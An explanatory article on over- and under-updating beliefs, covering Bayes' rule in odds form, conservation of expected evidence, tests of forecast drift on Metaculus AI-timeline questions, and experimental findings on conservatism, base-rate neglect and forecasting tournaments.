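# Over-updating and under-updating: moving a belief too far or not far enough on new evidence

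## What the terms mean and the standard they assume

Over-updating means changing a belief more than new evidence warrants, and under-updating means changing it too little. The terms are common among forecasters and on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning, and the related Effective Altruism Forum. People in these communities tend to state beliefs as probabilities, which makes it natural to ask whether a belief changed by the right amount.

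People apply these terms to themselves as well as to each other. In *Exercise*, a forum thread for owning up to past mistakes, one contributor wrote "I feel like I overupdated" about the importance of a topic that later seemed to be the wrong priority. In *A Personal (Interim) COVID-19 Postmortem*, the forecaster David Manheim (2020) admitted the opposite fault. Manheim had been "late to update about a number of things", and blamed an early underestimate of the pandemic on being slow to move from the base rate, the frequency of such disasters in the past. People who use the terms to criticise others may mean one person or a group. A reader of the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, asked why a researcher's new forecast was not "over updating on the release of a single model". A LessWrong writer titled a post about Metaculus, a site that pools many people's forecasts, *Is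 Metaculus Slow to Update?*

The terms refer to the size of a change in belief, which is easy to confuse with its speed. In *Update more slowly!*, a forecaster urged LessWrong readers to slow down. One reader objected that changing a belief by more or less than the evidence justifies is an error, however quickly one does the calculation. The forecaster agreed, and had used "slow" to mean thinking for five minutes before revising anything, since people who accept the first explanation they think of can err in either direction.

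Calling an update too large or too small assumes that a right size exists. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume gave the classic statement of this idea when he wrote that a wise man "proportions his belief to the evidence". Schwarz (2025), in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, argues that this standard fails when a person's evidence deteriorates and reveals less than it once did. In such cases, Schwarz holds, the person should keep the belief that the earlier, better evidence supported. When a person gains evidence instead, the usual standard is Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability that expresses Hume's idea as arithmetic.

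### How "update" became an everyday word

Statisticians spoke of updating a probability on new data long before LessWrong existed. The habit of saying "I updated" in ordinary conversation comes in good part from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the site, and from two short essays published in 2007.

Yudkowsky's *Update Yourself Incrementally* (2007) criticizes arguments that treat a single observation as either destroying a theory or leaving it untouched. Suppose the theory is that a coin lands heads 95% of the time. One toss in twenty should come up tails, so a single tail doesn't refute the theory. The tail is evidence against it, because a fair coin would produce tails ten times as often, but the nineteen heads around it are much stronger evidence in the theory's favor. Yudkowsky advises lowering the belief slightly after the tail and waiting for more tosses, which should raise it again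 if the theory is true.

The companion essay, Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007), opens with Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and in 1631 described their accusers' reasoning. The accusers took a bad life as proof of guilt, but also a good life, since witches pretend to be good. Both fear and calm in prison counted as proof too. Yudkowsky objects that this reasoning, besides being unfair, violates the rules of probability, because if a good life is evidence of witchcraft, a bad life has to be evidence against it.

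LessWrong's wiki had a page called "Update" by April 2009. In May an editor renamed it "Belief update", noting that the shorter title was "too unspecific". The definitions stayed loose. The *RAZ Glossary*, which accompanies Yudkowsky's collected essays, defines "updating" simply as revising one's beliefs, which anyone can do without a number in mind. "Over-updating" and "under-updating" also assume a standard, because they describe a revision as larger or smaller than it should have been.

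### Bayes' rule in odds form

A *credence* is the probability a person gives to a claim. The *prior* is the credence before taking a piece of evidence into account, the *posterior* is the credence afterwards, and an *update* is the change from one to the other. The *likelihood ratio* measures the strength of the evidence by how many times more probable it is if the claim is true than if the claim is false.

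Bayes' rule is simplest in odds. A credence of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, one chance for the claim against four chances against it. The rule is then

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 20%, and a piece of evidence turns up with probability 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.2 = 3. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 4 by 3 gives odds of 3 to 4, so the updated probability is 3 / (3 + 4), or about 43%. Counting cases gives the same answer. If 20 of 100 such claims are true, the evidence turns up for 12 of the 20 true claims and 16 of the 80 false ones, so 12 of the 28 claims with the evidence are true, which is again about 43%.

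Only the ratio matters. As Yudkowsky (2016), in *Introduction to Bayes' rule*, explains with a medical test, a positive result has the same force whether the test flags 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy or 60% of the sick and 20% of the healthy. The first test sounds better, and a positive result from it should move a doctor no further. (A negative result is another matter, and there the first test is the stronger.)

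Over-updating means moving a credence further than the prior and the likelihood ratio warrant, and under-updating means moving it less far than they warrant. By the same rule, dividing the odds a person ended with by the odds they started with gives the likelihood ratio they acted on, whether or not they had one in mind.

| Credence after the evidence (prior 20%) | Odds | Implied likelihood ratio | Verdict if the true ratio is 3 |
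|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1 to 3 | about 1.3 | under-updating |
| 43% | 3 to 4 | 3 | correct |
| 70% | 7 to 3 | about 9.3 | over-updating |

These implied ratios give two people something definite to argue about. The person at 70% is treating the evidence as about three times as strong as it is. If the evidence turns up 60% of the time when the claim is true, a ratio of 9.3 means it turns up only about 6% of the time when the claim is false. The real figure is 20%, and the person at 25% is behaving as though it were 45%.

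### Conservation of expected evidence

The absence of the evidence is also informative. In this example, the probability of *not* seeing it is 0.4 if the claim is true and 0.8 if it is false, so the likelihood ratio is one half. Odds of 1 to 4 become 1 to 8, and the credence falls from 20% to about 11%.

Before looking, the person does not know which way this will go, but can work out the chances. The evidence turns up with probability 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.28 and fails to turn up with probability 0.72. The average of the two possible posteriors, weighted by those chances, is

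0.28 × 43% + 0.72 × 11% = 12% + 8% = 20%,

which is the prior again. This always happens. Yudkowsky named the theorem *conservation of expected evidence*; as LessWrong's reference page notes, it is a case of what mathematicians call the law of total expectation. The proof takes two lines. Write H for the claim and E for the evidence. Either E occurs or it does not, so

P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not-E)
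= P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not-E) × P(not-E).

The left side is the prior, and the right side is the weighted average of the posteriors. In the example of 100 claims, the theorem means that the 20 true claims still total 20 after being sorted into a pile of 12 and a pile of 8.

The credence rises by about 23 points or drops by about 9, and the rise is less likely. Each shift multiplied by its probability comes to 6.4 points, so the two cancel. A small chance of a large shift one way balances a large chance of a small shift the other way. Someone who is already nearly sure of a theory should therefore become barely more confident when its prediction comes true and much less confident when it fails.

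The theorem requires any possible rise in credence to be balanced, on average, by a possible fall. Suppose the person who jumps to 70% agrees that the evidence had a 28% chance of turning up. For the average to equal the original 20%, that person must have been ready to drop to about half of one percent if it had not turned up. Few people who react so strongly to good news would have dropped that far without it. If they would have stayed near 11%, their credence was going to rise on average, to between 27% and 28%, merely because they looked. A person who can foresee that rise has a reason to revise at once, before any evidence arrives. This is also why a long run of forecasts can reveal an error that no single forecast would.

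The theorem doesn't show whether a likelihood ratio is right. A person can satisfy it while sincerely believing the evidence is three times stronger than it is, as long as they would overreact just as much to evidence against the belief.

### How an update goes wrong

The most direct mistake is to misjudge the likelihood ratio, often by forgetting an alternative. *Update more slowly!* gives the example of a woman who says she is psychic and correctly calls three coin flips in a row, all heads. She would do this by luck one time in eight, so the likelihood ratio for psychic powers over luck is 8. But a two-headed coin would explain her success just as well, so the flips are no evidence for psychic powers over a trick coin. Multiplying the odds that she is psychic by 8 ignores this alternative. Forgetting an alternative causes under-updating instead when that alternative would have made the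 evidence less likely.

A person who gets the ratio exactly right can still go wrong by neglecting the prior. In a teaching example from MIT OpenCourseWare (2022), a condition affects one person in 15,000. A certain feature of the eyes is present in 70% of people with the condition and 7% of people without it, a ratio of 10. Seeing the feature raises the odds to only about 1 in 1,500, so a doctor who hears "ten times more likely" and becomes nearly certain has updated far too much.

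Counting the same evidence twice causes over-updating. Suppose two newspapers each report something with a likelihood ratio of 3 for the earlier claim, which started at 20%. If the reporters worked separately, so that neither's mistakes make the other's more likely, the ratios multiply to 9 and the credence should rise to about 69%. If the second paper copied the first, its report adds nothing and the credence should stay at 43%. A reader who ends up near 70% in that case may have judged each report correctly and been wrong only about where the second one came from. Strittmatter, Pilditch and Lagnado, who study how people handle such cases, warn that overlooking the dependence leads to double-counting and to overestimating the probability of the fact in question. A person can also over-update by going over one good argument repeatedly and feeling surer each time. Dismissing independent reports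 as copies leads to under-updating.

The last mistake is to react to news that was *priced in*, meaning expected and so already reflected in the prior. The more strongly someone expected the news, the less it can move their credence. If they gave an announcement a 95% chance, its arrival cannot raise a credence of 20% above 0.20 / 0.95, or about 21%, or lower it below about 16%.

Scott Alexander's *Against Learning From Dramatic Events* (2024) applies the idea to the question of whether COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory. Alexander imagines someone who thinks it equally likely that virus research has a 33% or a 10% chance of causing a pandemic in any decade, which averages to roughly 21%. Proof that COVID-19 was a lab leak should raise this person's estimate for the next decade to 27.5%, and proof that it wasn't should lower it to 20%. Either answer would be dramatic news, but neither should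 change the estimate much for someone who already took the possibility seriously. Alexander allows exceptions for events that seemed so improbable beforehand that one instance should change a person's view a great deal, and for events that reveal that the model behind the forecast was wrong. The argument also assumes that the person had already thought about the risk. For someone who had never considered lab leaks, a large update might be correct.

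### What the accuser has to supply

Saying that someone over-updated presupposes a prior and a likelihood ratio. The person who says it usually states neither, and is often relying on their own.

People with different priors can rightly move by different amounts on the same evidence. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 takes someone from 20% to 43%, but it takes someone at 2% to just under 6%, and someone at 90% to a little over 96%. All three have followed Bayes' rule exactly, though someone comparing only percentage points would think the first had over-updated and the other two had under-updated. Two people can even move in opposite directions without either making a mistake. If a runner passes halfway in 62 seconds, a fan who expected 60 should become less confident of a record, and one who expected 65 should become more confident.

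The likelihood ratio can also depend on a person's other beliefs. *A Bayesian Aggregation Paradox*, a LessWrong post, shows that when one side of a question lumps several possibilities together, the ratio depends on how a person divides their credence among them. Two people can therefore agree on how well each possibility predicts the evidence and still disagree about how strong the evidence is. In the coin-caller example, suppose that a psychic or a cheat with a two-headed coin would always get three calls right, and that an honest guesser would do so one time in eight. Someone who thinks only 1% of non-psychics who make this claim are cheats should use a ratio of about 7.5 for "she is psychic", while someone who thinks half of them are cheats should use about 1.8.

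The accuser may also be wrong about which evidence changed the belief. Ryan Greenblatt, the researcher whose forecast drew the complaint at Redwood Research, replied that most of the shift had come from other evidence and that the new model only prompted him to write it up. If so, the reader had judged a response to a year's worth of evidence as if it were a response to one day's news.

A poor forecast can also come from a poor starting point. Manheim admitted to "too-strong priors" and to being slow to update on the data, which are separate failings. A person who starts at 0.1% and correctly moves to 0.3% has not under-updated, however badly things turn out. Manheim was unsure how to fix the habit of staying near the base rate, because doing so is usually right. If so, the bad result of early 2020 is only weak evidence of a fault in the method, since a sound method would also occasionally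 miss a rare disaster.

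## How a series of forecasts can reveal the error

In April 2022 the Metaculus forecast for the arrival of general AI moved about five years earlier. Yudkowsky complained on Facebook of "watching others slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions", and argued that a better Bayesian's beliefs would follow "a random epistemic walk". In May the forecast moved about another five years earlier after DeepMind released Gato, a single system that could handle language and play games. Yudkowsky wrote that he "didn't update off this".

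Critics argue that anyone who can foresee where their forecast is heading should move it there now. If this is right, a critic can show under-updating from a chart of past forecasts alone, without knowing anything about AI.

Jotto999 (2022), in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, quoted both remarks and objected that Yudkowsky had published no forecasts that anyone could score. Yudkowsky replied that in April he had implicitly predicted another shift within three years, and that it came within a month. Another reader thought this an easy prediction because the Metaculus median moved so much. That reader gave an 80% chance that the median would move five years earlier within three years, and an 85% chance that it would move five years later. Both happened, as the median went from June 2036 in July 2022 to July 2043 that September, and later came back to March 2038.

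The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made a more careful version of the complaint in a 2023 essay. Carlsmith had noticed people growing much more worried that AI would destroy humanity each time a better model came out. That makes sense if the model surprised them, but people who expected it should have been worried already. Suppose someone gives an 80% chance to a future model being "scary smart", and would put the chance of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Their credence in catastrophe today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. If they say 10%, they haven't accounted for the scary smart model they already expect.

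Carlsmith admitted a similar mistake. In 2021 Carlsmith put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that anyone would build the relevant AI systems by then at 65%. Together these imply about an 8% chance of catastrophe if someone does build them. Carlsmith realized that actually facing such systems would be more frightening than an 8% chance suggests, and soon more than doubled the 5% estimate.

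Conservation of expected evidence limits how likely a person can think a large rise in their credence is. Suppose someone at 1% thinks there is a probability q that they will later reach 50% or more. The average of their possible later credences is then at least q × 50%, even if their credence would drop to zero in every other case. That average has to equal their current 1%, so q can be at most 2%. In general, a person can assign a probability of at most 1/x to their credence growing x-fold or more.

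So a person who goes from 1% to 50% has either seen something they should have thought very unlikely or made a mistake. If it was a mistake, the 1% may have been too low all along or the 50% may be an overreaction, and the limit doesn't show which. Carlsmith warns against keeping a bad old number just to look consistent.

### Why rational forecasts drift

Lewis (2023), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, argues that Yudkowsky's "random epistemic walk" is a stricter condition than the theorem requires. The theorem constrains only the average change, so a forecast can drift one way most of the time if rare, larger jumps the other way offset the drift.

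Questions with a deadline show this best. Suppose an event has a 5% chance of happening in any given month, and the question is whether it will happen within 12 months. The chance of 12 quiet months is 0.95¹², or 54%, so the correct credence is 46%. After one quiet month only 11 remain, and the credence falls to 43%. The forecaster could have been 95% sure of this fall. Against it stood a 5% chance that the event would happen and send the credence to 100%:

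0.95 × 43% + 0.05 × 100% = 46%.

If the event doesn't happen, the credence falls every month, to 26% at the halfway point, 5% with a month to go and zero at the end. More than half of all perfect forecasts on such questions would follow this pattern. A forecaster who anticipated the decline by starting at 30% would be too low, since the event happens 46% of the time.

Lewis shows that the same thing happens without a deadline. In January 2022 Metaculus gave Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of being re-elected French president. Someone who agrees should expect that the next piece of news will probably favor Macron. Lewis suggests raising the forecast to 63% if it does and lowering it to 54% if it doesn't, which averages to 60% if good news has a two-in-three chance. After several pieces of good news, the forecasts will have climbed steadily.

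A person can even expect to grow more confident of something they think unlikely. Carlsmith describes a boat on a river with an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill, so the chance of death is 8%. A mile downstream there will be a sign if there is no waterfall. The passenger will probably see no sign, and will then put the chance of death at 10%. Someone who thinks AI will probably turn out safe can likewise expect to worry more as powerful AI gets closer, though the likely rise in the boat example is only two points.

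A commenter on Lewis's essay replied that drift is still some evidence of sluggishness, because sluggish forecasters drift more often than good ones. The commenter guessed at a likelihood ratio of 2 for the Metaculus forecasts but admitted the number was "fully made up". With that ratio, someone who starts out 50% confident that the forecasts are sluggish should become 67% confident after seeing drift. On a deadline question where nothing has happened, good and sluggish forecasters would both be lowering their numbers, so the ratio for a downward drift must be close to 1.

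Pooling many questions gets around this problem, because the rare jumps then count alongside the common small moves. *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* pooled about 1,000 yes-or-no questions, prompted by Scott Alexander's puzzlement at a forecast that fell almost every day. If forecasters updated too slowly, a rise one day would tend to be followed by another the next. On most questions, forecasts instead tended slightly to reverse the previous day's move, probably because of noise in forecasts with few contributors. On the busiest questions, changes on consecutive days had a weak positive correlation of perhaps 0.1, which disappeared within two days. This is little evidence that forecasters generally under-update, although a test over days could miss an error that takes years to correct.

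### What has to balance

The theorem applies to probabilities and to averages calculated from them, but people usually state AI timelines (forecasts of when a given level of AI capability will arrive) as medians. The median is the date by which they think the capability is as likely as not to have arrived, and expected revisions to it need not cancel out on average.

The median date in a forecast can slip predictably even when no one has made a mistake. For example, the earlier event with a 5% monthly chance, now without the deadline, has a median arrival in month 14, the first month by which the probability passes 50%. If the event doesn't happen in the first month, the outlook is unchanged, so the median is again 14 months away and the date slips by one month. If it does happen, the date comes forward by 13 months. The average change is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 13 = 0.3 months later. The mean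 arrival date starts at month 20 and either slips by one month or comes forward by 19, so its average change is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 19 = 0.

A forecaster's median can also drift toward earlier dates without any error in updating. Someone who gives a 45% chance to AI arriving in 2030 and a 55% chance to 2060 has a median of 2060. If they are about to learn which it is, their median can only stay at 2060 or drop to 2030. A forecaster on the Metaculus question described something like this in a comment on Jotto999's post. The forecaster's main doubt had been whether anyone would bother to combine language and game-playing in one system. Gato did that, and the forecaster's date moved from 2034 to 2026. That may have been the right response to losing the doubt, even though eight years is a large change for one model release.

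A reader of *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* proved that the expected upward and downward changes in log-odds don't necessarily cancel out, even when a forecaster updates correctly. Anyone checking a series of forecasts should therefore use plain probabilities, for which they do.

A 2019 LessWrong post, *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence*, describes other misreadings. One is the idea that a "yes" from a test means nothing unless the test can also give a "no". When awake, the post's author can look around, consider carefully whether this is a dream, and conclude that it isn't. In a dream, the author almost never thinks to check. The check therefore hardly ever gives the result "asleep", yet completing it is good evidence of being awake. If a "yes" raises a belief, the absence of a "yes" must lower it, and getting no answer counts as an absence.

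Another misreading leads to under-updating. The author used to ignore arguments from people who had looked for evidence on only one side, because they would have found something to say whether or not they were right. Following that rule strictly would mean rejecting a valid mathematical proof if its discoverer had never tried to prove the opposite. The author now recommends working out how convincing a case to expect from someone determined to make one. A stronger case than expected should raise the listener's credence, and a weaker one should lower it, even if it sounds favorable.

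### Comparing movement with uncertainty

In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, the economists Augenblick and Rabin (2021) turned conservation into a test that accounts for the size of each change. They compare how much a person's credence moves with how much more certain the person becomes. *Belief movement* is the sum of the squared changes in credence. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the credence, so it is 0.25 at a credence of 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a Bayesian with a correct prior, the expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

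Suppose someone's credence goes from 50% to 80%, down to 40% and up to 70%. The movement is 0.3² + 0.4² + 0.3² = 0.34, but uncertainty has fallen by only 0.04, from 0.25 to 0.21.

The proof starts with a single change from p to q, for which movement minus the fall in uncertainty equals (2p − 1)(p − q). The average q equals p by conservation, so the expression averages zero. It is positive when a credence above 50% falls or one below 50% rises, so excess movement is a habit of moving back toward 50%. The test can't detect errors in changes that start at exactly 50%, because the first factor is then zero, so it would pass someone who always went from 50% to 75%.

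Too much movement suggests over-updating, where the person gives too much weight to new evidence or too little to the prior. Too little movement suggests under-updating, where the person gives too little weight to the evidence or too much to the prior. Augenblick and Rabin can tell these causes apart only by comparing the person with a Bayesian who saw the same evidence, and that comparison is rarely available outside a laboratory.

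A single series of forecasts is weak evidence of error. On a question that starts at 50% and runs until the answer is known, the expected movement is 0.25, but a rational person's forecasts will sometimes move much more. Augenblick and Rabin prove that movement above about 2.07 should happen less than 5% of the time, and their simulations suggest that the true cutoff is nearer 1.31. Even at the lower figure, a single series would need about fifteen swings of 30 points to look suspicious. The series from 50% to 70% moved far less than that.

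Too little movement in a single series is even weaker evidence of error. In the quiet year described earlier, the credence fell from 46% to zero in twelve small steps. Its movement was about 0.02 and its fall in uncertainty about 0.25, which looks like gross under-updating, although every step was correct. The credence moves much more in years when the event happens, and this makes up the difference on average.

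The test therefore needs many series, and in a 2019 working paper Augenblick and Rabin applied it to three large collections. In the first, 3,408 volunteers had forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Their credences moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell. Some people seemed consistently more prone to this than others. Among those who made more forecasts than average, excess movement in the first half of a year had a correlation of 0.71 with excess movement in the second half. Careless reporting would also add movement, but to explain the whole excess, answers near 50% would need random errors with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points, which Augenblick and Rabin thought implausible.

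A baseball website's running estimates of who would win moved about 7% too little. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair moved 4.6% too much, or 1.2% excluding very small trades.

### Checking forecasts against outcomes

A person can satisfy conservation and still over-update every time. In the earlier 20% example, someone might move to 70% or 0.6% where Bayes' rule gives 43% or 11%, and nobody could predict a drift in their credence before the evidence arrives. The movement test doesn't detect the error at this stage either, because it relies on the same average.

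The error shows once the outcomes are known. Over 100 such claims, this person says 70% about 28 times, and only 12 of those claims are true. They say 0.6% the other 72 times, and 8 of those are true. Good *calibration* means that claims given a 70% chance turn out true 70% of the time, but here only 43% do. Later evidence can reveal the same error before the outcomes are known, because the 70% forecasts will tend to fall and the 0.6% forecasts to rise.

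The table compares four people on claims of this kind. The third column tracks each person until the answer is known. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a person's credence after the evidence and the outcome, counting true as 1 and false as 0, so a lower score is better.

| Response to the evidence | Credence if it appears / if it doesn't | Expected movement ÷ expected fall in uncertainty | Expected Brier score |
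|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 20% / 20% | 1.00 | 0.160 |
| Under-updates | 25% / 18% | 0.96 | 0.152 |
| Follows Bayes' rule | 43% / 11% | 1.00 | 0.140 |
| Over-updates | 70% / 0.6% | 1.66 | 0.168 |

The over-updater does worse than the person who ignored the evidence. The person who ignored it is also perfectly calibrated, since 20% of the claims are true, and passes the movement test. We can see that they missed something only by comparing them with someone more accurate.

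Calibration can miss over-updating too. Augenblick and Rabin describe a forecaster who forgets all earlier evidence and reports only what the latest piece implies. This person is well calibrated, but their forecasts swing back and forth without becoming more certain, which the movement test detects. To detect under-updating, Lewis suggests checking calibration separately for first forecasts and later revisions. If the first forecasts are well calibrated but the later ones are increasingly underconfident, the forecaster is probably updating too little. This check requires a long record across many questions.

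Lewis also explains why a crowd's movement toward one's own view is poor evidence of foresight. Suppose the crowd correctly gives 90% to each of ten events, and one person says 99% to all of them. Nine happen, so the crowd moves toward that person nine times out of ten. Yet the person's Brier score is worse, at 0.098 against the crowd's 0.090. (Lewis's figures are twice these because they come from a version of the score that counts both outcomes.) Yudkowsky may have been right about AI when the crowd was wrong, but we can't distinguish that from overconfidence by the crowd's movement alone.

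He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested whether language models' changes in credence were predictable and whether their forecasts were accurate. A Bayesian's credences should form a martingale, a series whose expected next value equals its present one. The researchers had models reason about various questions, including forecasting questions from Metaculus and the betting site Polymarket, and had another model judge how confident each was at the start and at the end. They then measured how well the starting credence predicted the change. Across models and types of question, high credences tended to rise further and low ones to fall further. Skew can't explain this, because the measure uses the average change and not just its direction. Stronger predictability also went with less accurate forecasts, which points to over-updating, with the models growing surer by going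 over their own arguments. If they had started out too cautious, their credences would have shown the same pattern but become more accurate.

*Exploring Metaculus' community predictions* reported a Brier score of 0.237 for yes-or-no questions in the artificial intelligence category, compared with 0.126 for all questions. Always answering 50% would score 0.25. The forecasts in that category evidently carried little information, but a poor score doesn't show whether the forecasters moved too much or too little. The score also doesn't cover the arrival dates that Yudkowsky complained about, and most of those questions were still years from having an answer in 2022.

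## How people update in experiments and forecasting tournaments

Whether people under-update or over-update depends heavily on the evidence. The oldest finding is that people usually don't move their beliefs far enough when given fairly strong evidence in a simple task.

### Conservatism and base-rate neglect

In the 1960s the psychologist Ward Edwards and a student, Larry Phillips, began comparing people's updates with Bayes' rule. In one of Edwards's problems, one urn of poker chips is 70% red and 30% blue, and another is 70% blue and 30% red. Someone picks an urn at random and draws twelve chips, eight red and four blue. Edwards reported that most people put the chance that the chips came from the mostly red urn at 70% or 80%.

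The correct answer is 97%. Each red chip favors the mostly red urn by a likelihood ratio of 7/3, and each blue chip cancels one red chip. That leaves four red chips and a combined ratio of (7/3)⁴, or about 30. Someone who answers 70% has moved only as far as a single red chip would justify. Edwards called this under-updating conservatism.

*Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases* (Benjamin, 2018) reviewed the experiments that followed and called inferring too little from the evidence "by far the dominant direction of bias". The review pooled results from 16 papers. It looked first at problems where both possibilities started out equally likely, so that people could go wrong only in handling the evidence. Measured in log-odds, people moved on average about a fifth as far as they should have, and 38% as far in experiments that paid for accuracy. For Edwards's urns, moving 38%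 of the correct distance gives an answer of 78%.

The shortfall grows with the amount of evidence. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described two decks of cards marked *a* or *b*. Two-thirds of the cards in the first deck were marked *a*, compared with one-third in the second. Some people were told that cards drawn from one of the decks included four *a*'s and two *b*'s, others eight and four, and others 40 and 20. The correct probabilities that the cards came from the first deck are 80%, 94% and 99.9999%. The median answers were 68%, 70% and 70%. People apparently relied on the proportion of *a*'s, which was the same in all three cases, instead of how many more *a*'s than *b*'s were drawn, which determines the correct answer. In other experiments that Benjamin reviewed, people took the number of draws into account, but not enough.

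People also give too little weight to the prior, an error called *base-rate neglect*. In Benjamin's pooled data, they gave it about 60% of its proper weight. This can cause over-updating even in someone who underestimates the evidence. In the earlier example, the prior was 20% and the likelihood ratio was 3. Someone who gives the prior 60% of its proper weight and the evidence 70%, Benjamin's average for a single draw, will end up at 48%, when Bayes' rule gives 43%. If they had started at 80%, the same evidence would take them to only 83%, when it should take them to 92%. So the same person can over-update on evidence that contradicts their prior and under-update on evidence that supports it.

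When the prior is 50%, neglecting the base rate makes no difference, which leaves only conservatism, the tendency to update too little. This fits an experiment in *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (2024), where people under-updated most when their priors were near 50%. They also under-updated more when the experimenters had given them reason to be confident in the prior.

### Weak evidence and strong evidence

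Benjamin's survey listed more than 500 experimental conditions of the simplest kind, and none used evidence with a likelihood ratio below 1.5. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2023), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, tested weaker evidence too. They told 500 people online that a computer had picked a green or a purple deck with equal probability. One deck had extra diamonds and the other had the same number of extra spades. Each participant saw the exact number of each suit in both decks, learned the suit of one card from the chosen deck, and estimated the chance that the deck was green. The 16 strengths of evidence ranged from a card that should move a person from 50% to 50.5% up to one that should move them to 95%.

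People over-updated on weak cards, treating the weakest as roughly twice as strong as they were, and under-updated on strong ones. They switched from one to the other at cards that should have moved them to 64%, a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. The table gives typical answers, calculated from the formula that Augenblick and colleagues fitted to their results.

| Correct credence after one card (prior 50%) | Likelihood ratio | Typical answer |
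|---|---|---|
| 51% | 1.04 | 52% |
| 55% | 1.2 | 56% |
| 64% | 1.8 | 64% |
| 80% | 4 | 76% |
| 95% | 19 | 88% |

Over-updating on one weak card is a tiny error in percentage points, but people receive weak evidence all the time, and small overreactions to a stream of news can add up to large swings. Most participants also paid for at least one card when the cards were too weak to be worth the price, and 81% bought too few when the cards were strong.

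Augenblick and colleagues argue that people over-update on weak evidence and under-update on strong evidence because they are unsure how strong the evidence is. Someone who can't tell will guess close to the usual strength, which is too high for weak evidence and too low for strong evidence. In support of this, people who scored higher on a short test of reflective thinking made both errors less, as did people who had already played more rounds.

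Of the 72 people in this experiment who saw a completely uninformative card, 69 answered exactly 50%. But they had started at 50%, so the experiment couldn't test whether uninformative evidence would shift a firmer belief. *Fooling Yourself* (2026) reports that some participants who had good reason to favor one answer went back to exactly 50% after a signal that favored neither. This was more common when the experimenters presented the signals as a story.

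Outside the laboratory, nobody knows the true strength of each piece of news. Augenblick and colleagues used the time remaining in a game as a proxy, since early scores usually reveal less about the winner than late ones. They compared how much beliefs moved with how much uncertainty fell, using more than five million bets on Betfair. In all five sports they studied, prices moved too much early in games and too little later, although in hockey the late shortfall didn't last to the end. The slight excess movement that Augenblick and Rabin had found on Betfair was therefore an average of these two opposite errors.

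Options on the S&P 500, which are in effect bets on where the American stock index will stand on a given date, showed the same reversal. Their prices moved too much until about ten trading days before that date, then too little. Option prices also reflect traders' dislike of risk, but adjusting for it barely changed the result.

### More than two possibilities

Edwards's urns and the two decks allow only two possible answers. In an experiment with more, reported in *Over- and Underreaction to Information* (Ba, Bohren and Imas, 2024), participants saw a ball from one of several bags and gave the chance that it came from each. People generally under-updated, the usual result, when there were two equally likely bags, but most over-updated when there were three, and the error kept growing as the number of bags rose to eleven.

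Ba and colleagues illustrate this with an investor whose asset is equally likely to be good, with a 70% chance of rising in price, or bad, with a 30% chance. If the price rises, the investor's credence that the asset is good should go from 50% to 70%. If the asset could also be one of three middling types, with chances of 60%, 50% and 40%, and all five types are equally likely, the same price rise should take the credence in the best type only from 20% to 28%, because middling assets often rise too. Ba and colleagues argue that people can't attend to every possibility, so they concentrate on the one the evidence most brings to mind, which here is the best type, and give it too much credence. This is the same mistake as forgetting an alternative, except that the experimenters have listed the alternatives.

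How far people update also depends on how surprising the evidence is. When one bag was much likelier than the other from the start, people over-updated on a ball that pointed to the unlikely bag and under-updated on one that pointed to the likely bag. Some even moved toward the unlikely bag after seeing a ball that pointed to the likely one. Base-rate neglect would have the same effects.

This helps to explain why laboratory researchers have mostly reported under-updating, while researchers who study investors and professional forecasters have more often reported over-updating. The laboratory tasks usually had two equally likely answers and fairly strong evidence, whereas investors face many possible outcomes and mostly weak news. However, Ba and colleagues expect under-updating even with many possibilities if the evidence doesn't rank them neatly from worse to better, or if people are unsure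 what the evidence means.

### Small steps in a forecasting tournament

For real events, researchers don't know the correct credence, so they look at which habits go with accuracy. In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) did this with over 400,000 forecasts on almost 500 geopolitical questions, from a tournament that an American intelligence research agency ran between 2011 and 2015. Their main analysis covered 515 people who had each revised forecasts on at least ten questions.

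The researchers measured how often each person revised a forecast and the average size of the revisions. Someone who went from 25% to 45% and then to 9% moved by 20 and 36 points, an average of 28. The typical participant made only two forecasts per question, about 20 points apart. The researchers measured updating habits on half of each person's questions and accuracy on the other half, to keep luck on particular questions from creating a link between the two.

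The most accurate forecasters made frequent, small updates. On a version of the Brier score where lower is better and always answering 50% scores 0.5, they averaged 0.29, while people who made infrequent, large updates averaged 0.43. Actively re-entering an old forecast was associated with slightly worse accuracy, so the good forecasters were not simply keeping their old forecasts.

These are correlations, and the details suggest that the small steps were largely a sign of skill. People who made small updates already had better first forecasts, so they had less to correct. Frequent updaters started no better than others but improved more over time. On 73% of the questions, timing was important and the status quo held, so good forecasters would often have lowered their forecasts a little at a time as the deadline approached. On the rest, the link between small updates and accuracy was about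 a third as strong and may have been due to chance.

Atanasov and colleagues also recalculated everyone's last forecast as if all their updates had been larger or smaller. Making every update 20% to 30% larger would have improved the average score by only 0.3%, and making them 30% smaller would have worsened it by up to 4%. About 65% of participants would have done better with larger updates and 25% with smaller ones. These results suggest that people under-updated slightly. But when the researchers compared how much forecasts moved with their initial uncertainty, they found too much movement, especially among people who made large updates.

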